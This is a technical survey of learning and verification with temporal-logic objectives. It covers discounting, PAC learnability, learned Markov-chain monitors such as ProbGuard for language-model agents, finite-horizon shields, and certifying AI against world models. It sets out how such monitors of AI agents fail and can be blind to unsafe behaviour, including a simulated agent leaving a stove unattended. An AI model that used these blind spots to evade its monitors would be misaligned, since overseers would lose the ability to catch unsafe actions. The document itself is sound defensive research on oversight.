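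### Discounting a temporal-logic formula

*Policy Synthesis and Reinforcement Learning for Discounted LTL* (Alur, Bastani and colleagues, 2023) applies discounting to whole formulas. With a discount factor λ, "eventually p" scores λⁿ if p first becomes true at step n. "Always p" scores 1 − λⁿ if p first becomes false at step n, and 1 if it never does.

In the main example, a system should stay in a safe state. One action never leaves this state, and a second leaves it with a tiny probability. Without discounting, a learner has to tell the two actions apart, however small that probability is. With discounting, both actions score close to 1 if the probability is small enough, so the learner can pick either. For a probability of one in a million and a discount factor of λ = 0.999, the second action scores 0.999. Discounting makes learning possible, but a robot that always takes the second action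 will still leave the safe state eventually.

Discounting can also make a robot do something the original formula forbids. Suppose the instruction is "always stay out of the zone, and eventually reach the charger", but the charger is inside the zone. No run satisfies this formula, so every policy scores 0 without discounting. With discounting, entering the zone at step n scores 1 − λⁿ for staying out and λⁿ for reaching the charger, and the combined formula gets the lower of the two. That lower score is highest when both are about 0.5, so for λ = 0.999, the best policy stays out of the zone for 693 steps and then drives in.

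A fixed horizon limits what a specification can express. Alur and colleagues point out that in a logic for finite runs, "p holds infinitely often" and "from some point on, p always holds" both mean that p holds at the last step. A robot told to visit the gate again and again would only have to be there at the last step. The engineer can avoid this by requiring a visit in every block of 100 steps.

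### Which objectives a learner can handle

An LTL formula has a finite horizon if there is some H such that the first H steps of any run settle whether the run satisfies it. *On the (In)Tractability of Reinforcement Learning for LTL Objectives* proves that an LTL formula has a PAC algorithm exactly when it has a finite horizon. Such an algorithm must find a near-optimal policy with high probability in every MDP, and the number of samples it needs may depend only on the numbers of states and actions, the accuracy and the confidence.

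The proof uses two MDPs in which the robot waits in one state with two actions. One action leads to safety with probability p per step, and the other leads to the zone with probability p per step. The MDPs differ only in which action is which, so a learner that hasn't seen an exit can only guess. To succeed with probability at least 1 − δ in both, it needs at least

ln(2δ)/ln(1 − p)

samples. For δ = 0.05, this is about 2,300 samples if p is 0.001 and 2.3 million if p is one in a million. As with the waiting state, p could always be smaller, so no fixed number is enough.

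The same construction works for every formula without a finite horizon. Any such formula has an endless run whose outcome can still change at any time. For example, a robot that has always stayed out of the zone may still enter it. The waiting state, or a loop of states that replaces it, is labeled so that waiting follows this run. One exit then preserves the outcome and the other reverses it.

Yang, Littman and Carbin (2023), in *Computably Continuous Reinforcement-Learning Objectives are PAC-learnable*, extend their earlier work to any objective that scores each endless run. They call an objective uniformly continuous if, for every margin η, there is some H such that any two runs sharing their first H steps have scores within η of each other. For discounted failure with γ = 0.999 and η = 0.01, H is 4,603, because 0.999^4,603 is just below 0.01.

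Every uniformly continuous objective has a PAC algorithm. The learner scores each run using only its first H steps and gives the resulting problem to an existing finite-horizon algorithm. An objective also has a PAC algorithm if a program can approximate the score of any run to any desired accuracy after reading finitely many steps. A suitable H can then be computed.

This definition is about runs, but it also implies that a policy's value is uniformly continuous in the transition probabilities. If scores lie between 0 and 1, scoring only the first H steps changes the policy's value by at most η in each model. The two H-step values differ by at most Hε/2, so the original values differ by at most Hε/2 + 2η. The engineer can choose a small η first, which fixes H, and then make ε small enough for that H.

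The criterion agrees with the earlier theorem for LTL. A formula gives every run a score of 0 or 1, so two scores that differ by less than 1 are equal. A uniformly continuous formula must therefore have a finite horizon. For objectives in general, the criterion is sufficient for learnability but not necessary. Yang and colleagues construct a learnable objective that does not meet the criterion, though they conjecture that the criterion covers most, if not all, learnable objectives in the literature.

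They also apply it to objectives that approach an LTL formula as their discount factors approach 1. Each objective is learnable at fixed discount factors, but the required H grows without limit as those factors approach 1. For discounted failure with η = 0.01, H is 4.6 million steps at γ = 0.999999.

### The ε-recurrence time

A learner can keep an infinite-horizon objective if it knows how soon a run shows its long-run behaviour. *A PAC Learning Algorithm for LTL and Omega-regular Objectives in MDPs* measures this by the ε-recurrence time. Here ε is a probability, not the row error. For a Markov chain, the ε-recurrence time is the smallest T such that, with probability at least 1 − ε, a run of T steps visits every state of some closed recurrent class at least twice. For an MDP, it is the largest such T over all policies that pick a fixed action in each state.

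Let ε = 0.05. Under patrol policy A, the robot's first step takes it into either the zone or a safe state, where it stays. It has visited that state twice after two steps, so T = 2. Under policy B, the zone is the only closed recurrent class, and the robot needs 29,957 steps to have a 0.95 probability of entering it and still being there one step later. The MDP's ε-recurrence time is therefore 29,957.

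If B never failed, its waiting state would be a closed recurrent class of its own, with T = 1, and the MDP's T would be 2. Data without a failure are consistent with both cases, so the learner needs a bound on T from another source. The paper derives one from the smallest positive transition probability, p_min. For this three-state example with p_min = 0.0001, the bound is about 22 trillion steps.

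Given T, the paper's algorithm uses a model in which any action it has tried too few times leads to certain success. The best policy in this model then tries these actions, and the algorithm runs that policy repeatedly for T steps at a time. It stops when it has enough samples of every action the current policy can take within T steps. With N states, each transition probability has to be accurate to within ε/(NT). The chance of success under any policy is then off by at most 3ε, so the chosen policy is within 6ε of the best.

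In one test, a robot on a small grid had to keep visiting two cells and avoid a trap. With 12 states, four actions, ε = 0.05 and T = 19, the formula requires about 71 million samples of each state-action pair for 90% confidence, and it guarantees only that the policy is within 0.30 of the best. In practice, the algorithm found an optimal policy in every run. For policies A and B, the same guarantee would take about 8 trillion samples per pair, although 30,000 steps under B give a 0.95 probability of seeing a failure. According to the paper, the formula's sample count may be larger than necessary.

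Fu and Topcu (2014), in *Probably Approximately Correct MDP Learning and Control With Temporal Logic Constraints*, study a robot much like the patrol robot. On a 10-by-10 grid with four types of terrain, it must keep visiting three regions and never enter unsafe cells. They reduce the task to reaching a set of states from which the robot can continue forever. Their horizon T must be long enough that the chance of reaching this set within T steps is close to the chance of ever reaching it. With T = 50, the robot had learned the terrain after 155,089 steps and found the optimal policy.

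The mission goes on forever, but its outcome is nearly settled after these 50 steps. An engineer who uses a finite horizon should say whether it is the length of the mission or the time by which the outcome is nearly settled, because only the second requires evidence about how quickly the chain settles.

### Optimality in the limit

The staged algorithm of Palasamudram and colleagues needs no bound on T or p_min. It applies to the patrol robot because the best policy is the one most likely to reach a state from which the robot can avoid the zone forever.

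Only finitely many policies pick a fixed action in each state, so the best value exceeds the next best by a fixed amount. The algorithm halves its error tolerance at every stage. Once the tolerance is below this gap and the guess for p_min is low enough, any policy that meets the tolerance is optimal. The permitted chance of failure also halves at every stage, so these chances have a finite sum and, with probability 1, only finitely many stages go wrong.

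To predict when the robot will settle on A, the engineer would need to know both p_min and the gap. Palasamudram and colleagues prove a lower bound on the gap, but for A and B that bound is about 4 × 10⁻⁵⁴, while the true gap is 0.9.

### Is a finite mission time an evasion?

According to *Learning Reachability-Based Safety Representations for Real-Time Robot Navigation* (2026), showing that a robot can avoid danger for a finite time doesn't show that it can do so indefinitely. Some of the controllers it covers need a set of states in which the robot can stay safe indefinitely, for example so that each short plan can end in one of them.

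However, the probability of ever failing is sometimes useless. *On the mechanical contribution of head stabilization to passive dynamics* (2020) compares simulated walking robots on randomly uneven ground. Every walker is certain to fall eventually, so the study compares the average number of steps before a fall. But this average can hide early failures. It is 10,000 steps for B and infinite for A, even though A fails on the first step in one run out of ten.

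Wu, Ong and Xue (2026), in *PAC Infinite-Time Safety Guarantees for Stochastic Systems with Unknown Probabilistic Distributions*, accept that finite-time guarantees are often enough for tasks with a definite mission, but say that many applications need permanent safety. They prove when permanent safety is possible for systems with known, continuous dynamics, a closed and bounded safe region, and random disturbances from a known bounded set. Such a system has a positive chance of staying safe forever from some starting state if and only if the safe region contains a robust invariant set, which no possible disturbance can push the system out of. The safe state that A reaches is like such a set, and B has none.

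The method computes an invariant set without data, then uses sampled disturbances to bound the probability of reaching that set safely within K steps. If K is 20 and each step goes as planned with probability at least 0.9975, the system stays safe forever with probability at least 0.95. If the certifying function has ten adjustable coefficients, about 10,400 samples give 95% confidence. The guarantee can extend forever because the method assumes that the engineer already knows every disturbance that can occur (a support assumption).

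A finite mission time is the right specification if something ends the mission, such as an empty battery or a scheduled overhaul, but it ignores later failures if the robot carries on after H steps. Repeating the check at every step doesn't necessarily fix this. *Myopically Verifiable Probabilistic Certificates for Safe Control and Learning* (2024) considers two kinds of repeated check, one for the next H steps and one for the time left until a fixed end. Suppose the robot may continue whenever its chance of failing in the next 1,000 steps is below 10%. B is certain to fail eventually, but it passes this check before every step until it does. A check against a fixed end avoids this problem.

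If the robot returns to base every 1,000 steps and restarts the mission, A loses its long-run advantage over B because each restart repeats A's first-step risk.

### Justifying and reporting H or γ

An engineer can set the horizon H from a battery's capacity or a maintenance schedule. The discount factor γ is harder to justify, because it describes a mission that has the same chance of ending after every step. Its meaning also depends on the length of a step. With γ = 0.999, the average patrol lasts about 17 minutes if a step takes one second, but only 20 seconds if a step takes 0.02 seconds. To keep the 17-minute average with the shorter step, the engineer would have to raise γ to 0.99998.

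*Active Reachability Learning for Humanoid Recoverability Monitoring* (2026) describes a monitor that predicts whether a humanoid robot will regain its balance within three seconds (150 steps of 0.02 seconds). This horizon is equivalent to an endless one if, whenever the robot can recover, the value being tracked reaches its lowest point within that time. The paper states this assumption, so other researchers can test it on longer runs.

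A limit on the risk per step cannot replace an estimate of the risk over the whole mission. In an experiment in *Probabilistic Control Barrier Functions* (2025), a risk of at most 0.1 per step guarantees only a 12% chance of staying safe for 20 steps.

An engineer can still use discounting to train a policy, then report the undiscounted failure probability over the mission time and several longer horizons, each with its error bound. Longer horizons have wider bounds, but they can make policies easier to compare. With a row error of 0.00002, the bound is 1 percentage point at 1,000 steps, which is too wide to separate policy A's 10% failure probability from policy B's 9.5%. At 10,000 steps the bound is 10 percentage points, but B's failure probability is then 63%, so A is clearly safer.

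## A learned Markov model that warns about an AI agent: error bounds computed from the data

A household robot controlled by a language model turns on the stove and then goes to fetch a parcel from the porch. Staying away for more than ten minutes would break a safety rule. A monitor that only checks the rule at each step detects the problem when the ten minutes are up. *ProbGuard* (Wang, Poskitt and colleagues, 2026) describes a monitor that can warn earlier. This monitor learns a Markov chain from records of an agent's past runs and uses it to compute the probability that the current run will reach an unsafe state.

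The warnings are only as reliable as the learned chain. When the support is known, a reachability probability is continuous in the transition probabilities, but its slope can be arbitrarily large, as the waiting state with two rare exits showed. The theory behind ProbGuard gives a way to compute a bound on that slope from the learned chain.

### How the monitor works

ProbGuard reduces each situation to a few yes-or-no facts. In the stove example, these are whether the stove is on, whether the robot is in the kitchen, and whether it has been away longer than the limit. Each combination of these three facts is a state, so there are at most eight states. ProbGuard turns every recorded run into a sequence of states and counts the moves between them. The robot left the state "in the kitchen, stove off" 184 times, and 31 of these moves were to "in the kitchen, stove on". The learned probability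 of that move is 31/184, or about 17%.

Someone who knows the domain also lists the transitions that can't happen, such as a crashed car going on to reach its destination.

During a run, the monitor identifies the current state and looks up the probability of staying safe from there. If that probability is below a threshold θ, the monitor either stops the agent or adds a warning to the language model's prompt. With θ = 0.9, a predicted 86% chance of staying safe triggers a warning. The program can compute the probabilities for all states in advance, so a lookup takes less than 50 milliseconds with 32 states.

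Some rules have deadlines, such as requiring a car to set off within ten seconds of a green light. For these rules, ProbGuard adds a countdown to the state, much like the automata in the two-coin example, so a missed deadline becomes an ordinary target state.

### Detection, false alarms and lead times

Wang, Poskitt and colleagues tested ProbGuard on simulated household tasks, with an agent that used GPT-4o-mini, a small language model released in 2024. They learned the chain for each task from 30 runs.

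| Intervention | Threshold θ | Unsafe runs | Completed tasks |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | – | 40.6% | 59.4% |
| Stop the agent | 0.3 | 29.2% | 49.0% |
| Stop the agent | 0.5 | 21.4% | 41.1% |
| Stop the agent | 0.7 | 5.2% | 20.3% |
| Stop the agent | 0.9 | 2.6% | 10.4% |
| Add a warning to the prompt | 0.9 | 14.1% | 47.7% |

Stopping the agent at θ = 0.9 prevents 94% of the unsafe runs, but it also prevents 82% of the task completions. A monitor that stopped runs at random would reduce both by the same percentage, so the predictions are only somewhat better than chance. Warning the agent instead works much better, cutting unsafe runs by 65% and completed tasks by only 20%. Part of this gain may come from the warning itself, since a reminder about the stove could make the agent more careful even if the prediction were wrong.

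The driving tests used Apollo, a self-driving system that combines neural networks with hand-written rules and contains no language model. ProbGuard warned before every violation in seven scenarios. The table gives the range and median of the scenarios' average lead times, along with the share of safe runs that set off an alarm:

| Threshold θ | Lead time, range | Lead time, median | False alarms |
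|---|---|---|---|
| 0.3 | 0.01 to 15.8 seconds | 6.2 seconds | 0% |
| 0.5 | 0.01 to 23.0 seconds | 9.3 seconds | 75% |
| 0.7 | 0.8 to 38.7 seconds | 15.8 seconds | 100% |

The longest lead time, 38.7 seconds, has no practical value, because at that threshold every safe run also set off an alarm. At θ = 0.3, the threshold that matters, three of the seven lead times are under a second, and one is 0.01 seconds, less than the 0.1 seconds the monitor needs to compute its prediction.

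At its strictest threshold, REDriver, an earlier driving monitor, gave more warning time than ProbGuard at θ = 0.3 in three scenarios, less in two and the same in two. Wang, Poskitt and colleagues give false-alarm rates only for ProbGuard, so this comparison doesn't show which monitor is better.

### Laplace smoothing

If the engineer knows the support, Laplace smoothing keeps unseen moves in the model by adding a small number α to the count of every possible move. A move seen n_ij times in n_i departures from a state with k possible next states then gets the probability

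(n_ij + α)/(n_i + kα)

Suppose the drone flies for 100 minutes, lands nine times and never crashes. With α = 1, the learned crash probability is 1/103 per minute, and the chance of ever crashing is 1/(1 + 10), or 9%. With α = 0.1, the chance of ever crashing is 1%. The true chance is 20%. Smoothing keeps the learned crash probability above zero, but with so little data, the estimate depends mostly on α.

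The algorithm ProbGuard is based on chooses a separate α for each state, so that smoothing changes a row by at most a tenth of the permitted sampling error. ProbGuard instead uses α = 1 everywhere, which makes little difference in a state with thousands of visits. But in a state with ten visits and four possible next states, a move that never occurred gets a probability of 7%. If that move leads to danger, smoothing alone can set off an alarm.

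### The conditioning of a chain

For a given number of steps ℓ, the conditioning of a chain, written Cond, is the smallest probability of leaving the undecided region within ℓ steps, taken over all undecided states (those outside the target that can still reach it). If two chains have the same support and differ by a row error of at most ε, their reachability probabilities satisfy

|x̂ − x| ≤ ℓε/Cond

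To prove this, let E be the largest difference between the two chains' reachability probabilities over all undecided states. Compare the learned chain with a hybrid that follows the true chain for ℓ steps and the learned chain after that. The learned chain and the hybrid differ only in the first ℓ steps, so their reachability probabilities differ by at most ℓε.

Now compare the hybrid with the true chain. They behave identically for ℓ steps, and by then the run has left the undecided region with probability at least Cond. If it has left, it is either in the target or in a state from which neither chain can reach the target, because the supports are the same. In both cases nothing is left to disagree about. Otherwise, the remaining difference is at most E. So

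E ≤ ℓε + (1 − Cond)E

and solving for E gives the bound.

In the earlier example of the waiting state with two exits, the bound is twice the true error. The row error is 0.000001, and the learned model gives a failure probability of 0.75 instead of 0.5, an error of 0.25. The chain leaves the waiting state in one step with probability 0.000002, so the bound is 0.000001/0.000002 = 0.5.

The factor of 2 arises because the bound counts the full row error ε at each step, when ε/2 is enough. With ε/2, the bound is exact in this example and follows from the earlier bound, which is ε/2 times the expected number of undecided steps. In each block of ℓ steps, the chain leaves the undecided region with probability at least Cond, so leaving takes at most 1/Cond blocks on average, or ℓ/Cond steps.

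The ratio ℓ/Cond can be a very poor estimate of the true number of steps because the algorithm uses the smallest ℓ for which Cond is positive. For the random walk with 100 steps between failure and goal, ℓ is 50, the minimum number of steps from the middle to either end. The walk ends in exactly 50 steps only if every step goes the same way, which has probability 2/2⁵⁰. The ratio is then about 28 quadrillion, although the walk lasts 2,500 steps on average. The proof works for any ℓ, and ℓ = 1,750 lowers the ratio to about 3,800. An engineer interested in one target can get a better estimate by solving one linear system for the expected number of undecided steps in the learned chain.

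### A stopping rule that uses only the learned chain

The two chains play the same role in the theorem, so the bound also holds with the conditioning of the learned chain, which the engineer can compute. Let B be the largest value of ℓ/Cond over all possible targets. To get every reachability probability right to within d with confidence 1 − δ in a chain with m states, the algorithm keeps sampling until the number of visits to each state is at least

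(1.1B)² × (2/d²) × ln(2m/δ) × [1/4 − (|1/2 − p̂| − 2d/3)²]

Here p̂ is the estimated probability of a move out of that state, and the algorithm uses whichever move requires the most visits. The part after (1.1B)² is the number of samples needed to estimate one transition probability to within d. The transition probabilities must be about B times more accurate than the answer, which takes B² times as much data. The factor of 1.1 allows for smoothing.

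For three states, d = 0.1 and 95% confidence, the rule requires at most 290 visits per state if B = 1 and 29,000 if B = 10. As the data accumulate, the learned chain approaches the true one and B stabilizes, so the algorithm eventually stops. But nobody can predict when, because B depends on the unknown chain.

The rule needs two corrections in practice. It tests the data again after every run, and Kueffner and colleagues warned that ordinary confidence intervals aren't enough for this. The engineer should use a confidence sequence instead. The proof by Wang, Poskitt and colleagues also uses the largest error in any single transition probability instead of the row error. The spare factor of 2 covers the difference in a state with two or three possible next states. In a state with more, small errors can add up to a much larger row error, so the engineer needs more data.

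The guarantee is meant to cover all CTL path properties, including "until" properties, not only reachability. No learner can offer the same for all LTL formulas, as the two-coin example showed. A refined version of the conditioning counts a state as decided if it is certain to reach the target. This greatly reduces B in many chains, but it is valid only for plain reachability. If the waiting state's two exits both eventually lead back to it, every state is certain to reach failure at some point, so the refined conditioning is perfect. But the chance of reaching failure before safe is still a/(a + b), which is just as sensitive to errors in a and b as before.

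### Experiments with the learning algorithm

The algorithm's developers tested it with the refined conditioning, d = 0.1 and 95% confidence. The largest chain had 200 states and 40,000 transitions, each with probability 1/200. This chain is an easier case than one would expect from its size, because it is certain to reach every state from every other.

The learning was repeated 1,000 times on each of two three-state chains to check the estimated probability of failing before returning to the start. The error stayed within 0.1 in 999 repetitions on one chain and 995 on the other, and only 950 were required. Learning a chain for all CTL properties took about four to seven times as many observations as learning one for this property alone.

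A repair model with 64 states and nine components of three types was the exception. The state in which all nine components have failed is extremely rare, but one CTL property concerns what happens after it, so the algorithm has to visit that state many times. This took so long that the developers ran the test once instead of 100 times. Estimating the chance of a total failure is much easier, because never encountering one during learning is enough to conclude that it is rare.

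### How much data ProbGuard would need

Wang, Poskitt and colleagues computed B for their own models, with d = 0.1 and 95% confidence. In the household models, B ranged from 1 to 481, and the guarantee required between 530 and about 100,000 runs, but their models used 30.

In the driving models, B was between 10 million and 100 million. Even at the lower end, the stopping rule requires more than 5 quadrillion visits to every state. Apollo records ten states per second, so reaching that count for a single state would take about 18 million years of driving.

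The cause is that a car's state rarely changes. It stays the same from one record to the next with probability above 99.9%, and many moves have a probability below 0.00001. Some of these probabilities may come from smoothing, since an unseen move gets about 0.00001 if the car has been in that state 100,000 times. For a rule without a deadline, such as "never collide", the engineer could avoid much of the problem by recording a state only when it changes, because how long the car stays in a state has no effect on where it ends up. In the two-exit chain, recording only changes turns two exits with probability 0.000001 into two moves with probability 0.5, although it still takes as long to observe the exits.

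For driving, Wang, Poskitt and colleagues instead use plain counting and a weaker guarantee, which requires only 185 to 1,016 runs. This works because, as in the cooling-pump case, a chain learned from complete runs has a failure probability from the starting state equal to the share of runs that failed. The engineer is therefore estimating a single proportion, and B doesn't matter.

But this guarantee covers only predictions made at the start of a run, and a monitor issues most of its warnings later. If three of 185 runs pass through a state in which a pedestrian is close to the car, the prediction from that state may rest on three observations. If none of those three runs crashed, plain counting gives a crash probability of 0.

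### When the guarantee applies

Even with enough data, the guarantee bounds only sampling error. It assumes that the yes-or-no facts contain everything relevant to the agent's next move, that the agent behaves as it did in the recorded runs, and that the list of possible moves is correct.

Wang, Poskitt and colleagues acknowledge that an incomplete set of facts makes predictions inaccurate. Suppose half of the robot's trips away from the stove last two minutes and the other half last 20. The model has one state for "away for less than ten minutes". Over one trip of each kind, the robot spends 12 minutes in that state and leaves it once by returning and once by breaking the rule. The learned chain therefore gives each exit a probability of 1/12 per minute and predicts a 50% chance of a violation for as long as the robot is in that state. More data would not correct this, even though a robot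 that is still away after three minutes is certain to break the rule.

Adding a state for each minute away would fix this example. Language-model agents are harder to describe, because their next action can depend on anything in the conversation so far. An engineer can check whether a state leaves out relevant history by grouping visits to that state by what came before. If the next moves differ between groups by more than chance would explain, the chain isn't Markov. But each fact added to the state can double the number of states, which leaves less data for each one.

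A new version of the language model or a new prompt can change the transition probabilities without changing the states. In the household model with B = 481, a row error of 0.0002 is enough to raise the error bound to about 0.1, which is the tolerance. A model update that changes one action in 10,000 could cause a row error that large. Most updates would have a smaller effect than this worst-case bound, but after an update the guarantee doesn't apply until the engineer collects new runs.

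The model's prediction also depends on which users were recorded. Suppose the agent leaves the stove unattended in 1% of runs with experienced users and 20% of runs with beginners, who interrupt it more often. If 10% of the recorded runs were with beginners, the model predicts 2.9%. If half of the later runs are with beginners, the true rate is 10.5%. Mixing users can also break the Markov assumption, as cold days did for the pumps, because an early interruption suggests that the user is a beginner and will interrupt again.

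ProbGuard's warnings also change the agent. The chain describes an agent without warnings in its prompt, so it no longer describes the monitored agent after the first warning. If the warning works, the chain will overestimate the danger for the rest of the run.

The theorem requires the exact support, that is, the exact list of possible moves, but ProbGuard's list can omit possible moves and include impossible ones. If the engineer gives the agent a new tool, such as a remote control for the oven, the agent may make moves that aren't on the list. The list also includes every move that nobody has ruled out, so smoothing can add routes to danger that don't exist.

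### A shield with a finite horizon

*RECREG* (Goodall and Belardinelli, 2026) uses a different error bound to protect a reinforcement learner. The system trains one policy to collect reward and a backup policy to stay safe. Before each action, a "shield" computes the chance of a violation if the agent takes that action and then follows the backup policy. If that chance exceeds the limit for that step, the backup policy acts instead. The limits for all steps must add up to no more than the limit for the whole run.

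The budget should also include the risk of starting with the backup policy, which these limits don't cover. Suppose the limit for the run is 5% and the backup policy has to take the first step, which fails with probability 4%. If the shield then allows an action with a risk of almost 4.5%, the total risk is about 8%, although the step limits add up to 5%.

The shield looks only H steps ahead. Goodall and Belardinelli assume that if an action's chance of ever causing a violation is above the limit, its chance of causing one within H steps is above the limit too. This is reasonable for a car that can no longer stop in time or a submarine about to run out of oxygen. It is false for the leaking controller, which is certain to fail eventually but has just under a 1% chance of failing within 20 steps. With H = 20 and a limit of 1%, the shield would never stop it.

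Given this assumption, the linear bound from the simulation lemma applies. If the row error is at most 2d/H, the computed risk is off by at most d, so the shield subtracts d from its limit. (The published proof gives an error of d/2, but the error for the leaking controller comes close to d. The margin is still large enough when the shield computes the risk exactly.) The bound does not depend on the support or the conditioning, and it uses the horizon H in place of B. In the experiments, H was between 2 and 50.

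The number of visits to each state-action pair must grow like (H/d)² times the number of states. For a 20-by-20 grid with five actions, H = 4, d = 0.0005 and a failure probability of 0.0001, the standard inequality gives about 9 billion visits per pair. Restricting the model in advance to at most five possible next squares per move reduces this only to about 650 million.

In practice, the shield works with far less data, but performance can suffer. The table compares a shield that knows the true transition probabilities with one that estimates them:

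| Task | States | Required safety | Safety, known / learned | Reward, known / learned |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Media streaming | 20 | 96% | 95.1% / 98.5% | −21.4 / −22.9 |
| Bridge crossing | 400 | 95% | 100% / 99.8% | 1.00 / 1.00 |
| Mini Pacman | 8,124 | 99% | 99.7% / 98.4% | 1.00 / 0.06 |

In Mini Pacman, the learned shield narrowly fails to meet the safety requirement, and the agent collects almost no reward.

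Goodall and Belardinelli also tested a version for the Atari game Seaquest, in which a neural network predicts the next frames. One rule required the player's submarine to surface within 30 steps of picking up a diver. The shielded agent's violation rate was 86% lower than an unshielded agent's, and its score was slightly higher. But this version has no measured row error, and its limit of 1% per step is far too loose to guarantee anything over a 27,000-step game.

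*Robust PAC Learning of Concurrent Stochastic Games* also has a stopping rule that the learner can check from its own data. The learner stops once the largest row error it can't rule out, multiplied by H², is small enough. Halving the error takes four times the data, so the number of samples grows like H⁴. The bound has H² instead of H because it also covers total rewards.

### Certifying AI systems against a world model

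Some researchers hope to certify advanced AI systems in a similar way. *Towards Guaranteed Safe AI* (Dalrymple et al., 2024) proposes combining a world model, which describes mathematically how an AI system's actions affect the world, with a specification of acceptable outcomes. A verifier would then prove that the system meets the specification in the world model. The proposal is a framework rather than a finished method, and it leaves open how accurate the world model must be.

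Suppose a certificate has to be right to within 0.001 over a million actions. If nothing else is known about the system, the linear bound for Markov chains allows a row error of at most two in a billion. A single unseen harmful move with a probability of one in a billion would reach that limit, and ruling out such a move in just one state takes about 3 billion observations, as it did for the pumps.

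Knowledge of the system can greatly reduce this. If the outcome is settled within ten actions on average, a row error of 0.0002 is small enough. A verifier could also use an interval model to make the proof cover every set of transition probabilities consistent with the data. But someone still has to justify the intervals, the list of possible moves and the choice of states, which a proof about the world model can't do.
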